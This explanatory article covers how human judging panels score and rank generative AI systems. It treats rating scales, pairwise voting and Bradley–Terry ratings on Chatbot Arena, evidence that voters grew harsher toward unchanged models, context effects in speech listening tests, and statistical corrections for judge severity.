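# How human judging panels evaluate rapidly improving generative systems

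## How does a panel's judgment become a ranking?

Generative systems are programs that produce text, images, speech, music or video on request. Much of their output, such as a condolence letter, has no correct answer that a computer could check it against, so developers, researchers and prize committees ask people to judge it. A judging panel is any group of people whose verdicts are combined into a score, a ranking or a prize. Its members, called judges, may be paid or unpaid and need not be experts.

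The largest panels are open to anyone. On Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, members of the public put requests to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Speech researchers recruit smaller panels, from about a dozen listeners to a few hundred, to score synthetic voices. Professionals grade work in their own field against a marking scheme, as examiners do with essays. Arts juries award prizes. In 2022 the judges at the Colorado State Fair gave first place in a digital art category to a picture that Jason Allen had produced with the image generator Midjourney. These panels differ in size, expertise and the time each judge spends, but the form of the verdict matters most for turning verdicts into a ranking.

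### Scoring one item at a time

In an absolute rating, a judge scores a single item against a standard they hold in mind. The most settled version comes from speech research, where listeners rate a sample from 1 to 5 and the average is called the mean opinion score. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a test for synthetic speech in Pashto, follows the International Telecommunication Union's standards for such tests and labels the five steps Bad, Poor, Fair, Good and Excellent. Each listener has to rely on their own idea of "Good" speech and apply it consistently to every sample.

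Listeners may also differ about what they are rating. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, warn that "naturalness", the quality usually tested, is underspecified. *PashtoTTS-Bench* tells listeners to imagine a native speaker and to ignore mispronunciations. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) varies the wording, collecting ratings under four instructions. One leaves "natural" undefined, and another asks how human-like the speech sounds.

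A rubric describes in writing what earns each score, so judges don't have to supply the whole standard themselves. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the technical report on a Korean model that handles text and speech, a 3 means noticeable awkwardness but no major trouble understanding, and a 5 means speech nearly indistinguishable from a human voice. Listeners must still decide how much awkwardness counts as noticeable.

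A mean opinion score depends on the listeners, the question and the recordings, so it does not measure a system's distance from perfection. For *TTSDS2* (2025), Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell recruited 200 native English speakers to judge 20 speech systems released between 2022 and 2024. Each listener scored 30 samples in groups of five, and one sample in every group was a recording of a real person. The best system, E2-TTS, averaged 3.41 and the worst 1.98. The real people averaged only 3.70, although a human voice should score close to 5 on the HyperCLOVA rubric. Some of the recordings were noisy, and some were of children. Because scores depend on the test in this way, Cooper and colleagues advise researchers never to compare them across separate tests. Researchers who want to show that their system beats a rival should play both to the same listeners.

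### Comparing two

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees or hears two items together and picks the better one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, draw on older psychology of judgment to distinguish this from an absolute verdict: a comparison depends on the difference between the two items, while an absolute verdict depends on a reference in the judge's memory. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons for their site because they saw no way to hold a large and changing public to one grading rubric.

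Cooper and colleagues add that comparisons can reveal finer differences than opinion scores, but they don't always do so. The 200 listeners in the speech experiment also compared synthetic samples with real recordings, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). Vevo, a system whose opinion score was 3.36 against 3.70 for real speech, scored +0.08 in the comparisons with a margin of error of 0.18, so the listeners showed no clear preference. E2-TTS, which was narrowly ahead of Vevo on opinion scores, scored −0.23. The two methods put different systems first, and only the opinion scores separated Vevo from real speech.

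Chatbot Arena is the best-known panel whose judges compare answers. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues launched it in 2023 with a table of nine models based on 4,700 votes (*Chatbot Arena*). A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before casting a blind vote, and the names appear only afterwards. Votes cast with the names showing do not affect the official ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the list. The company may show new and leading models more often, and it reweights the votes to keep this from distorting the scores.

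Context can still influence votes when judging is blind. Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site converts into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same maker as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its calculation.

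The voting buttons that Chiang and colleagues describe included "tie" and "both are bad" for people who could not choose. A voter who presses "both are bad" is rating the answers against an absolute standard, not just against each other. Chen and colleagues model this standard as a threshold of quality that an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. If the better answer falls below the threshold, the voter rejects both. Otherwise the voter picks the better one. A demanding voter and a forgiving one can therefore agree about which answer is better but press different buttons.

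### From votes to ratings

A pile of votes on pairs is not yet a ranking, because many pairs never meet. In September 2024, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Arena's data covered 129 models and 1.37 million comparisons, but only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs. The usual way to fill the gaps is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every system one number, its rating, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two ratings. On the scale that chess players know as Elo, the formula is

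P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's rating minus B's. With equal ratings each side wins half the time. With a gap of 400 points the odds are ten to one.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds in each pairing are 60 to 40, or 1.5, which corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70.4 points. A therefore stands about 141 points above C. The odds multiply to 2.25, so A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if no judge has compared the two.

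With many systems, the gaps rarely fit together this neatly, so a computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. The predicted votes depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every system would not change them. A high rating therefore shows that judges preferred a system's answers to the alternatives, not that the answers were good.

The formula also converts rating gaps on a leaderboard into expected win rates. On 22 November 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) listed 427 models using 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the second-place model, which it should beat about 51 times in 100. It should beat the fifteenth-place model, 34 points behind it, about 55 times in 100, and Granite 4.1 8B, a small model rated 1,305, about 78 times in 100.

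The model assumes that one number per system is enough. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings can reproduce those preferences. Strengths can also vary by task. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the open model Llama-2-70b-chat on samples of 30 requests per topic, using another AI model as the judge instead of a human panel. GPT-4 won 97% of the contests on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations. A single rating averages over such differences, and the average depends on what visitors ask.

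Arena first used Elo's own procedure, which updates ratings after each contest:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

In the Elo system, a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as a half, and K sets how far a rating can move after each contest. With K at 32, a system that should win 60% of the time gains about 13 points for a win and loses about 19 for a defeat. Recent contests weigh more than old ones, which suits chess players, whose strength changes, better than it suits chatbots. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that then ran the site, says the group switched to Bradley–Terry because it had the full history of votes and most models do not change, so the order of the votes should not matter. Ratings had swung considerably under Elo.

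Ties made up 20.4% of the comparisons in the September 2024 data, so the ranking needs a rule for counting them. LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, which treats a pair of models that split the votes evenly the same as a pair that every voter called a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* tests 30 configurations of the ranking model, including some that give ties their own probability, based on older work by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson.

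Every rating also has a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the votes so far. Arena converts these intervals into a "rank spread", which runs from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Two models count as tied if their rank spreads overlap, even if the table lists one above the other.

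### Severity, noise and agreement

A simple measurement model explains what these procedures do with the differences between judges:

score = quality + judge's severity + noise

Severity is how much lower one judge scores than another on the same work, so it enters the score as a negative number for a harsh judge. Noise is whatever would change if the same judge scored the same item again. Suppose system A deserves 4.0 and system B deserves 3.6. If A goes to a judge who marks half a point low and B goes to one who does not, A gets 3.5 and B gets 3.6, so B ranks above A even though neither judge made a mistake. Organisers can avoid this by having every judge score every system, as the HyperCLOVA test did, or by estimating each judge's severity and correcting the scores for it.

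Pairwise comparison largely removes the effect of a judge's severity, because the same judge sees both items and the severity cancels when their scores are subtracted. The difference is then the gap in quality plus some noise. If that noise follows a logistic distribution, the probability that one item beats the other is given exactly by the Bradley–Terry formula. A "both are bad" vote still depends on severity, because it depends on the voter's threshold for what counts as bad. Averaging over more judges reduces the noise, but if all the judges become harsher together, the average still falls.

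To find out how far judges agree, researchers give two of them the same items. Here two imaginary judges have each compared systems A and B on 100 requests:

| | Judge 2 prefers A | Judge 2 prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 prefers A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Judge 1 prefers B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose two judges each choose between two options on 100 requests. One splits the votes 50–50, the other splits them 60–40, and they agree on 70 requests. If they had voted at random at those same rates, they would have agreed on 50 on average (0.5 × 0.6 plus 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.50). Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieve, which here is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

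Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. To check the quality of Arena's votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students re-judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, blind and with a search engine to check facts. Two of these experts agreed 89.8% of the time. But one preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 89.4% of battles and the other in 86.9%, so they would have agreed about 79% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa near 0.5. The public's votes matched the first expert's in 72.8% of cases, slightly below the roughly 75% expected by chance. (Both calculations treat each verdict as a plain choice between the two systems.) Chiang and colleagues cite agreement of 72% to 83% between public and experts as a sign of good votes, but for individual battles this is weaker evidence than it looks. It matters less for the ranking, because the public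 preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of the same battles. Judges can disagree a good deal about single items and still put two systems in the same order, at least when one is much better.

### Verdicts as training material

Developers also use such verdicts to build the systems. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn a high predicted reward. The reward model commonly uses the Bradley–Terry formula, replacing the difference between two ratings with the difference between two predicted rewards. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that the procedure assumes that each judge has a real preference and that the question captures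 it, and they argue that both assumptions often fail on contested matters of value. Since July 2026, Arena has also used reward models based on its users' votes to rank models, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026).

Both uses require people to be able to tell better work from worse. Scalable oversight means methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not reliably judge unaided, for instance by showing them a second system's criticisms of the work.

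Rapid improvement makes judging harder in three ways. Judges' standards can shift, so that unchanged work earns a lower score (rater drift). The differences between the best systems can become too small to see (saturation). *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) estimates that reliably detecting a 55% win rate takes around a thousand votes. Judges may also lack the knowledge to notice a large difference, as when someone without mathematical training compares a sound proof with a fluent one that contains an error. More votes from such judges give a more precise estimate of how convincing each proof looks, rather than of whether it is sound.

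## Do judges grow harsher as the systems improve?

Users of almost every popular chatbot have complained that it "got dumber". Sometimes they are right, because a company can change the model without changing the product's name. The model behind ChatGPT, for example, behaved differently on several tests in June 2023 than it had in March. But people judge a chatbot against what they expect, so one that has not changed could still disappoint users who have grown used to better ones. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in everyday use because the models, the users and the questions all change at the same time.

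To separate changes in the judges from changes in the systems, researchers need a long series of verdicts on an unchanged system from people who do not know which system they are judging. Chen and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had accidentally collected such a record.

### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged chatbots

The study uses Arena's public log of votes from 1 May 2023, two days after the site added its "both are bad" button, to 14 August 2024. Many of the models in the log were frozen versions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish dated versions that they leave unchanged, such as gpt-4-0314, and other developers release a model's trained parameters (its weights) for anyone to download. Chen and colleagues counted 106 models as frozen and excluded 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to a model that changed over time. That left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen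 models.

Their measure of harshness is the share of votes for "both are bad". Written as a formula, their threshold model is:

both are bad if max(q_A, q_B) < r

Here q_A and q_B are the quality the voter perceives in each answer, and r is the threshold. A voter who sees the answers as a 6 and a 4 picks the first if the threshold is 5 and rejects both if it is 7.

Even if the models stay the same, voters can reject more answers because they raise their standards, because they look more closely and notice more flaws, or because the answers get worse, for instance when people ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in the first two cases, since the change is in the voters.

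A plain count of rejections would mislead, because Arena kept adding better models and retiring weaker ones. The study therefore compares each pair only with itself:

chance of "both are bad" = α(pair) + β × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own constant, α, which accounts for the quality of its two models. The slope, β, is the average monthly change within pairs. It was 1.71 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.18, against an average rejection rate of 17.1%. For 2024 alone, which supplied 92% of the votes, it was 1.91 points.

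Weighted by votes, the median pair stayed on the site for only 2.1 months, so the long trend combines many short, overlapping ones. The few pairs that lasted at least six months show a slower rise of 1.10 points a month. The simplest check compares early and late votes on the same fourteen pairs, each judged at least 50 times in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. Rejections rose in all fourteen, and the average rejection rate went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The late votes came about five months after the early ones, so the rate rose about 1.5 points a month. One of these pairs was gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, among the strongest match-ups of 2023, so the rise was not limited to weak models.

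The order of the models barely changed after late 2023. The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while the share of ties stayed level. Among the votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two thirds, and in 2024 that share changed by 0.00 points a month. Within the margin of error, it could have risen or fallen by a total of 1.9 points by mid-August, while rejections rose by about 14 points. If voters had become careless, the stronger model's share should have fallen towards one half. It did fall in the first months of the data, when votes were few, to as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and it recovered only part of that.

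Across the whole site, the effects of better models and harsher voters roughly cancelled out, which Chen and colleagues compare to a treadmill. Based on the ratings, a typical model from August 2024 should score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles at the start and 20.6% at the end.

### Did something other than the judges change?

To rule out other causes, Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation on narrower sets of votes and with more variables held fixed. Each row below also compares every pair of models only with itself.

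| Votes or comparison | Rise in "both are bad" (percentage points a month) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the request | 1.63 |
| Easy requests in English with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between any two changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
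| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The most obvious alternative explanation is that requests got harder, since people ask for more as they learn what chatbots can do. The log doesn't include the text of the requests, but a language model had labelled each one for features such as complexity and specialist knowledge, using the same criteria throughout. Adjusting for those labels hardly changes the trend. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because everything the log records about the requests and conversations explains only 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair.

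A method devised by the economist Emily Oster estimates how much the missing text could matter by assuming that unrecorded features of the requests distort the trend in proportion to the recorded ones. Under this assumption, the trend would vanish if a full description of the requests explained 23% of the variation in votes, and would be about one point a month if it explained 10%. Individual votes are noisy, so 23% would be a lot, but checking the true figure would require the text. The rise was 1.61 points a month among prompts that the log flags as sent by many people, but with a standard error of 0.96, this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

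A company can also change a fixed model's hidden instructions or length limit. Either change would usually affect how much the model writes, so the study tracked the length of answers. Only eight of the 40 models it checked counted as stable. Among the others, llama-3-70b-instruct's answers grew by 5.9% a month. Rejections rose more slowly among the stable models than overall, so such changes may have contributed to the overall rise. But the stable models also cover a different period and set of opponents, and their rejections still rose by more than a point a month.

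Arena's programmers changed the voting page 56 times, eleven of them substantially. If a redesign had made the rejection button easier to notice, rejections should have jumped on that date. At the eleven larger changes, rejections moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points, the same as on dates chosen for comparison. On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, rejections rose by 8.7 points for no clear reason, as traffic increased from about 5,800 to 7,500 battles a day. Excluding that last week, the trend is 1.56 points a month.

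The rise also appears among 24,508 voters whose votes span at least a month, when each is compared only with their own earlier votes. It appears again when the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, although that result rests on only 11,642 votes. The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in a household or office. Even so, these results suggest that a change in who votes doesn't fully explain the rise. Research on online reviews usually attributes a product's falling ratings to such a change, because enthusiasts buy first and sceptics follow, and Arena's early visitors may well have been enthusiasts too.

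Practice on the site explains part of the change. Within the same month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to be rejections. Newcomers also became harsher. A voter's first recorded verdict on a given pair was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" in August 2024 than in May 2023. These newcomers had no recorded history on Arena, so they probably brought their standards from elsewhere. They may also have been different kinds of people from those who came a year earlier.

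Together, the tests make it likely that the judges changed, but they provide less evidence of why. The study has no record of which other chatbots the voters used. The average rating of Arena's models also rose in almost a straight line with time (a correlation of 0.99), so any other influence that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well. The arrival of a new best model had no consistent effect. Rejections of frozen pairs fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, but rose by about five points when GPT-4o appeared that May.

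The votes also don't show whether voters have come to expect more or have become better at spotting errors, such as invented facts. The difference matters to anyone who relies on human verdicts, because only the second makes voters better judges. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to tell the two apart.

Standards can also become more lenient. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where clients' average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in the quality of the work.

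### What has happened since August 2024?

Rising standards among judges no longer offset the systems' improvement. Gostev (2026), a member of Arena's staff, reports in the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* how often voters rejected both answers in battles between the site's top 25 models. The rate was roughly 17–20% before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, and to about 9% in the latest period. On software requests that Arena classes as expert work, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

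Voters may have kept getting pickier even as the rejection rate fell. Gostev did not hold the models or the requests fixed, and under the threshold model a falling rate means only that perceived quality rose faster than the voters' bar. Rejections of expert answers in mathematics and physics rose to a peak around the end of 2024, then dropped steeply. Gostev attributes such increases to rising expectations and changes in what people ask, not to worse models.

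Some evidence suggests that the requests did change. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which LMArena published in July 2025, reports substantially more hard requests and more coding requests than before that April. However, LMArena had also switched to a different model for labelling requests. In its own check, the new model identified 60% of the hard requests and the old one 49%, so some of the increase may come from the switch. The same release includes the full text of 140,000 conversations with their verdicts, including "both are bad". Researchers could use these to compare verdicts on similar requests, which the older log does not allow, but they cover only about three months.

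Expectations can also push ratings up. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 2026) gave 162 people one of six models and a web page that described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. The participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, people whose page oversold the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for people whose page undersold it. By the end, the first group had lowered its opinion and the second had raised its own, but a gap remained. The description made no difference to the scores GPT-5 gave the finished work.

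High expectations don't necessarily make judges harsher. Someone who expects a great deal of a particular model may be disappointed by it and still rate it higher than someone who expected little. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, which keeps beliefs about a particular model from influencing the result. Judges still bring expectations about what chatbots in general should be able to do, and these could raise the standard they apply to every model.

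Morabito and colleagues also found that the change in people's opinions was related to how far the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it. The quality of the work they had produced did not predict the change. Participants reported their own opinions, expectations and confidence, so a generally good or bad mood could have affected all three.

### Old voices in new company

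Old speech recordings allow an even more consistent comparison than a frozen chatbot, which still writes a new answer to each request. The Blizzard Challenge, a contest for synthetic voices that began in 2005, has a public archive of recordings and listeners' scores.

In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate the best representative of each older technology from the 2013 contest alongside four modern neural-network systems. The old systems scored a full point lower than in 2013 on a scale of 1 to 5. Their ranking stayed the same, but one difference between them that had been statistically clear in 2013 no longer was.

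The old voices' scores could have fallen because nine years had passed or because the voices were now being compared with better systems. The same researchers then ran four experiments that repeated and extended the 2013 contest. According to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, an account from ADAPT, the Irish research centre where Le Maguer and Harte worked, the experiments confirmed that modern systems sound better than the old ones. They also found that a system's mean opinion score changes when better or worse systems are included in the test. The team concluded that researchers use the score as an absolute measure, although it behaves more like a relative one.

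A larger re-test, *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021), supports the same conclusion. It covered 187 systems, including recordings of real people, mostly from contests held between 2008 and 2020. Each of 304 listeners scored one sample from every system. Within each contest, the new ranking closely matched the original, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

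The scores themselves moved more, typically by 0.33 points for the 2008 contest, 0.76 for 2011 and 0.40 for 2016. If listeners had become a little harsher every year, the 2008 scores should have moved the most, but the 2011 scores did. This is only a rough test of drift, because the published figures give the size of the shifts but not their direction, and the new listeners were native Japanese speakers rating English speech.

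Cooper and Yamagishi then tested directly whether a system's ratings depend on the other systems in the test. For *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023), they ranked the 187 systems by score and repeatedly discarded roughly the lower half, leaving sets of 93, 46, 23 and 11. The new listeners were all native speakers of English, and each heard only one of these sets. In the original test, nobody gave a 1, the lowest score, to any sample from the top eleven systems, but listeners who heard only those eleven gave many 1s.

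Range-equalizing bias is the tendency to use the whole rating scale, whatever the quality of the work. The system whose score fell most was the best entrant from the 2011 contest, which had averaged 4.12 when listeners rated it among all 187 systems. It lost 0.89 points when they heard it among the top 23 and 1.28 points when they heard it among the top 11. The switch from Japanese to English listeners may explain part of both losses, but it can't explain the 0.39-point difference between them, because the top-23 and top-11 tests both used native English speakers.

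Listeners only partly adjusted their scoring to the range of systems they heard. Even in the smallest set, they gave high scores more often than low ones, although they had not heard the bad systems to make these sound good by contrast. Cooper and Yamagishi take this as a sign that listeners keep some absolute standard. The narrower test also helped listeners separate good systems. Of the 55 possible pairs among the top eleven, only two differed significantly in the original test, compared with 25 in the smallest test.

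The same bias may explain why published ratings of Tacotron 2, a speech system, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi stress that these figures aren't directly comparable, because the listeners, sentences, training data and scale steps differed. But they suspect that researchers have been unintentionally narrowing their tests as they compare each new system with better rivals.

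If judges grow harsher mainly because they hear a system alongside others, scores should hold steady when they hear one system on its own. Camp, Kenter and colleagues checked this at Google in *MOS vs. AB* by repeating tests from the previous year with the same recordings and questions. In each test that produced a mean opinion score, listeners heard a single system. The first and second scores differed by 0.015 points on average, with a margin of error of 0.021, so there was no sign of growing harshness. The researchers chose a period too short for them to expect progress in speech synthesis to lower the scores, and a test over ten years might end differently. Still, eight months in 2024 were enough for Arena's voters to become noticeably harsher.

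*Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation*, a 2025 overview by Bailly, André and other speech researchers from about 18 institutions, lists sensitivity to context as one of the established weaknesses of mean opinion scores.

### Two theories of a moving standard

Psychologists had explanations for such shifts long before anyone rated a chatbot. Adaptation-level theory, which Harry Helson set out in a book of 1964, holds that people judge anything against a reference that pools what they have experienced of its kind. In its simplest form:

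verdict = perceived quality − average quality experienced so far

People judge an item against the average of their past experience, so as that average rises, an unchanged item looks worse. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell called the result a hedonic treadmill, because people who keep getting better things end up about as satisfied as before. The theory fits Arena's newcomers, who could have formed their standards by using other chatbots before voting.

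Range-frequency theory, which Allen Parducci published in 1965, concerns the labels on a rating scale. It says that a label depends on where an item sits among the items the judge has met. The usual formula combines two positions:

verdict = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is the item's position on a scale from the worst item (0) to the best (1). F is the share of the other items that it beats, and w sets the relative weight of R and F.

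Suppose a listening test contains three old voices with true qualities of 20, 40 and 60, plus a human voice at 100, and that w is one half. The best old voice is halfway up the range (R = 0.50) and beats two of the three others (F = 0.67), so its verdict is 0.58, or 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. If four modern voices with qualities between 75 and 90 are added, the range stays the same because the human voice was already at the top. But the best old voice now beats only two of seven others (F = 0.29), and its score falls to 2.6. The gap between the best and second-best old voices also shrinks, from about 1.2 points to 0.8. Real listeners' scores changed in much the same way in the re-run of the 2013 contest, where the old systems lost a point, kept their order and became harder to tell apart.

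The theory also casts doubt on tests such as MUSHRA, a popular remedy. ADAPT reports that Le Maguer, King and Harte recommend these tests until something better exists. In a MUSHRA test, listeners rate several systems together with a high-quality reference and one or more "anchors", fixed samples meant to pin down the scale. Anchors can fix the range, but the mix of samples within it can still change. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier experiment in which changing the number of good and bad samples shifted the scores even though the anchors stayed the same. Cooper and colleagues add that tests of synthetic speech have no true anchors, so the MUSHRA-like scores from these tests are relative too.

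### Why did one strong answer make no difference?

The speech results seem to clash with one finding from Arena. In listening tests, an unchanged voice can score a point lower because of the other systems in the session. On Arena, Chen and colleagues found that voters did not judge a frozen pair more harshly after a battle that featured a strong model. For every 100 points added to the rating of the better model in the previous battle, the chance of a rejection changed by −0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. When the researchers compared each voter only with themselves, the figure was −0.25, so voters were very slightly milder after meeting a strong model. Arena picks the models, so voters had not chosen the strong model themselves.

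Differences in exposure may explain much of the conflict. In the smallest of the speech tests, each listener rated 176 samples, all from the top eleven systems, whereas the Arena test measures the effect of a single battle. If people judge against an average of everything they have seen or heard, a whole session can shift that average substantially, while one more answer barely changes it.

In the Arena figures, rejections of frozen pairs rose from month to month by 7.32 points for every 100 points added to the average rating of the models on the site. As a rough check, suppose that better models caused all of this rise and that each voter's standard is the average of their last hundred encounters. One encounter would then account for a hundredth of the effect, or about 0.07 points. The first estimate, −0.11, allows an increase of roughly that size at most, so it rules out a standard that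 resets with every answer, but not one that people build up over a hundred answers or more. The estimate of −0.25 is harder to reconcile with a standard built up that slowly, because its margin of error excludes even an increase of 0.07 points.

The two kinds of test also differ in what people can judge an output against. A listener who has five labels and no use for the recording outside the test can compare it with little except the other recordings, so it is natural to save the top label for the best of them. An Arena voter has usually made a request, and can reject both answers if neither fulfills it. The voter's previous battle may have been on a different subject, which would make it a poor standard for the next. These differences probably matter, but nobody has varied them within one experiment.

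If that is right, the two fields have observed different kinds of harshness. A voice whose rating falls by a point when it is tested alongside stronger systems should regain much of that point when tested alongside its old rivals, because listeners base their standard on what they hear in the session. Arena's newcomers seem to arrive with their standard already formed, and changing the models would not remove it. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would measure how long that standard lasts. One group would work with stronger AI and another with weaker AI on matched tasks. Both groups would then judge the same saved pairs of answers, choosing the better answer and saying whether each was acceptable, and would judge again after a delay.

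## How can a change in the judges be told from a change in the system?

Companies that run an AI system often pay people to score its work every week or two, and they treat a rising average as a sign of improvement. The average also changes when different people do the scoring or the same people change their standards. In one recent case, adding a stricter reviewer hid almost all of an improvement.

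### How a new reviewer hid an improvement

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, the firm's reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches and scored each on nine criteria, such as response delay, audio quality and conversation structure. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index, which they report in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread around their average.

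Two reviewers did nearly all the scoring. Reviewer A worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took about half of each batch. B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's for interviews from the same batches. Each batch's average was therefore:

average = quality + (B's share of the batch × B's severity) + noise

When B takes half of a batch, the average falls by 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.4 standard deviations, even if the agent has not changed.

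Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by 0.13. Reviewer B scored 43% of the August batch, which lowered its average by 0.34. Without that effect, the average would have risen by 0.48. Over the whole period, the raw trend was 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the adjusted trend was 0.102. Reviewer A scored part of every batch, so A's scores alone provide a check that needs no adjustment. They rose by 0.124 a month.

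B was stricter than A on only some criteria. The two reviewers differed by 1.40 standard deviations on response delay, where they had to decide how long a pause was too long, but they largely agreed about whether the video had frozen. B was also less likely than A to report a critical failure, such as sound and picture falling badly out of step. B's arrival therefore made the agent look worse on the index but better on critical failures. The raw rate of critical failures fell by 1.16 percentage points a month. After adjustment, it fell by 0.78 points a month, which could be due to chance. Each criterion needs its own correction, because a single correction for B's harshness would have made the agent look even better on critical failures.

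### Estimating each judge's severity

To make such a correction, organisers need judges whose work overlaps. They divide each batch at random between at least two judges, so that neither gets the harder interviews, and compare the judges' averages within each batch. Both judges saw the same version of the agent, so a gap larger than chance would produce comes from the judges. The average gap across batches estimates the difference in severity, and subtracting it puts all the scores on one judge's scale. The organisers compare batches only after this adjustment. If both judges score the same recordings, the organisers don't have to assume that the two halves of a batch were equally hard.

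Two judges who never score the same batch can still be compared through a third. If A and B score one batch, and B and C later score another, adding the A-to-B and B-to-C differences in severity gives C's severity relative to A. But if A leaves before B starts and no other judges link them, lower scores after the change could mean either a harsher judge or a worse agent.

Educational testing has a more detailed version of this method, the many-facet Rasch model. It predicts how likely a judge is to give each score, so it doesn't have to assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies this form to ratings of summaries:

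log(P(k + 1) / P(k)) = quality − severity − criterion − threshold(k)

P(k) is the probability of score k. Severity is positive here for a harsh judge. The criterion term is larger for qualities on which high scores are rare, and the threshold is larger where moving up from k to k + 1 is hard.

Suppose a summary has a quality of 1, the criterion term is 0 and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5. For a lenient judge with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side equals 1, and when choosing between a 3 and a 4, the judge gives the 4 about 73% of the time. For a harsh judge with a severity of 0.5, it equals 0, and the judge gives the 4 half the time. With enough overlapping ratings, a computer can use the scores to estimate the quality of each summary and the severity of each judge.

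Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) argue in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that AI developers need such models more than examination boards do. Boards use large pools of trained, experienced markers, while developers often hire small temporary groups in which a few unusual judges can shift the results. Their version of the model gives each judge separate thresholds, so it also identifies judges who avoid the ends of the scale.

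To test their method, researchers adjusted ratings that OpenAI had collected from 15 judges, who scored news summaries from 19 sources, including several AI models and human writers. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers.

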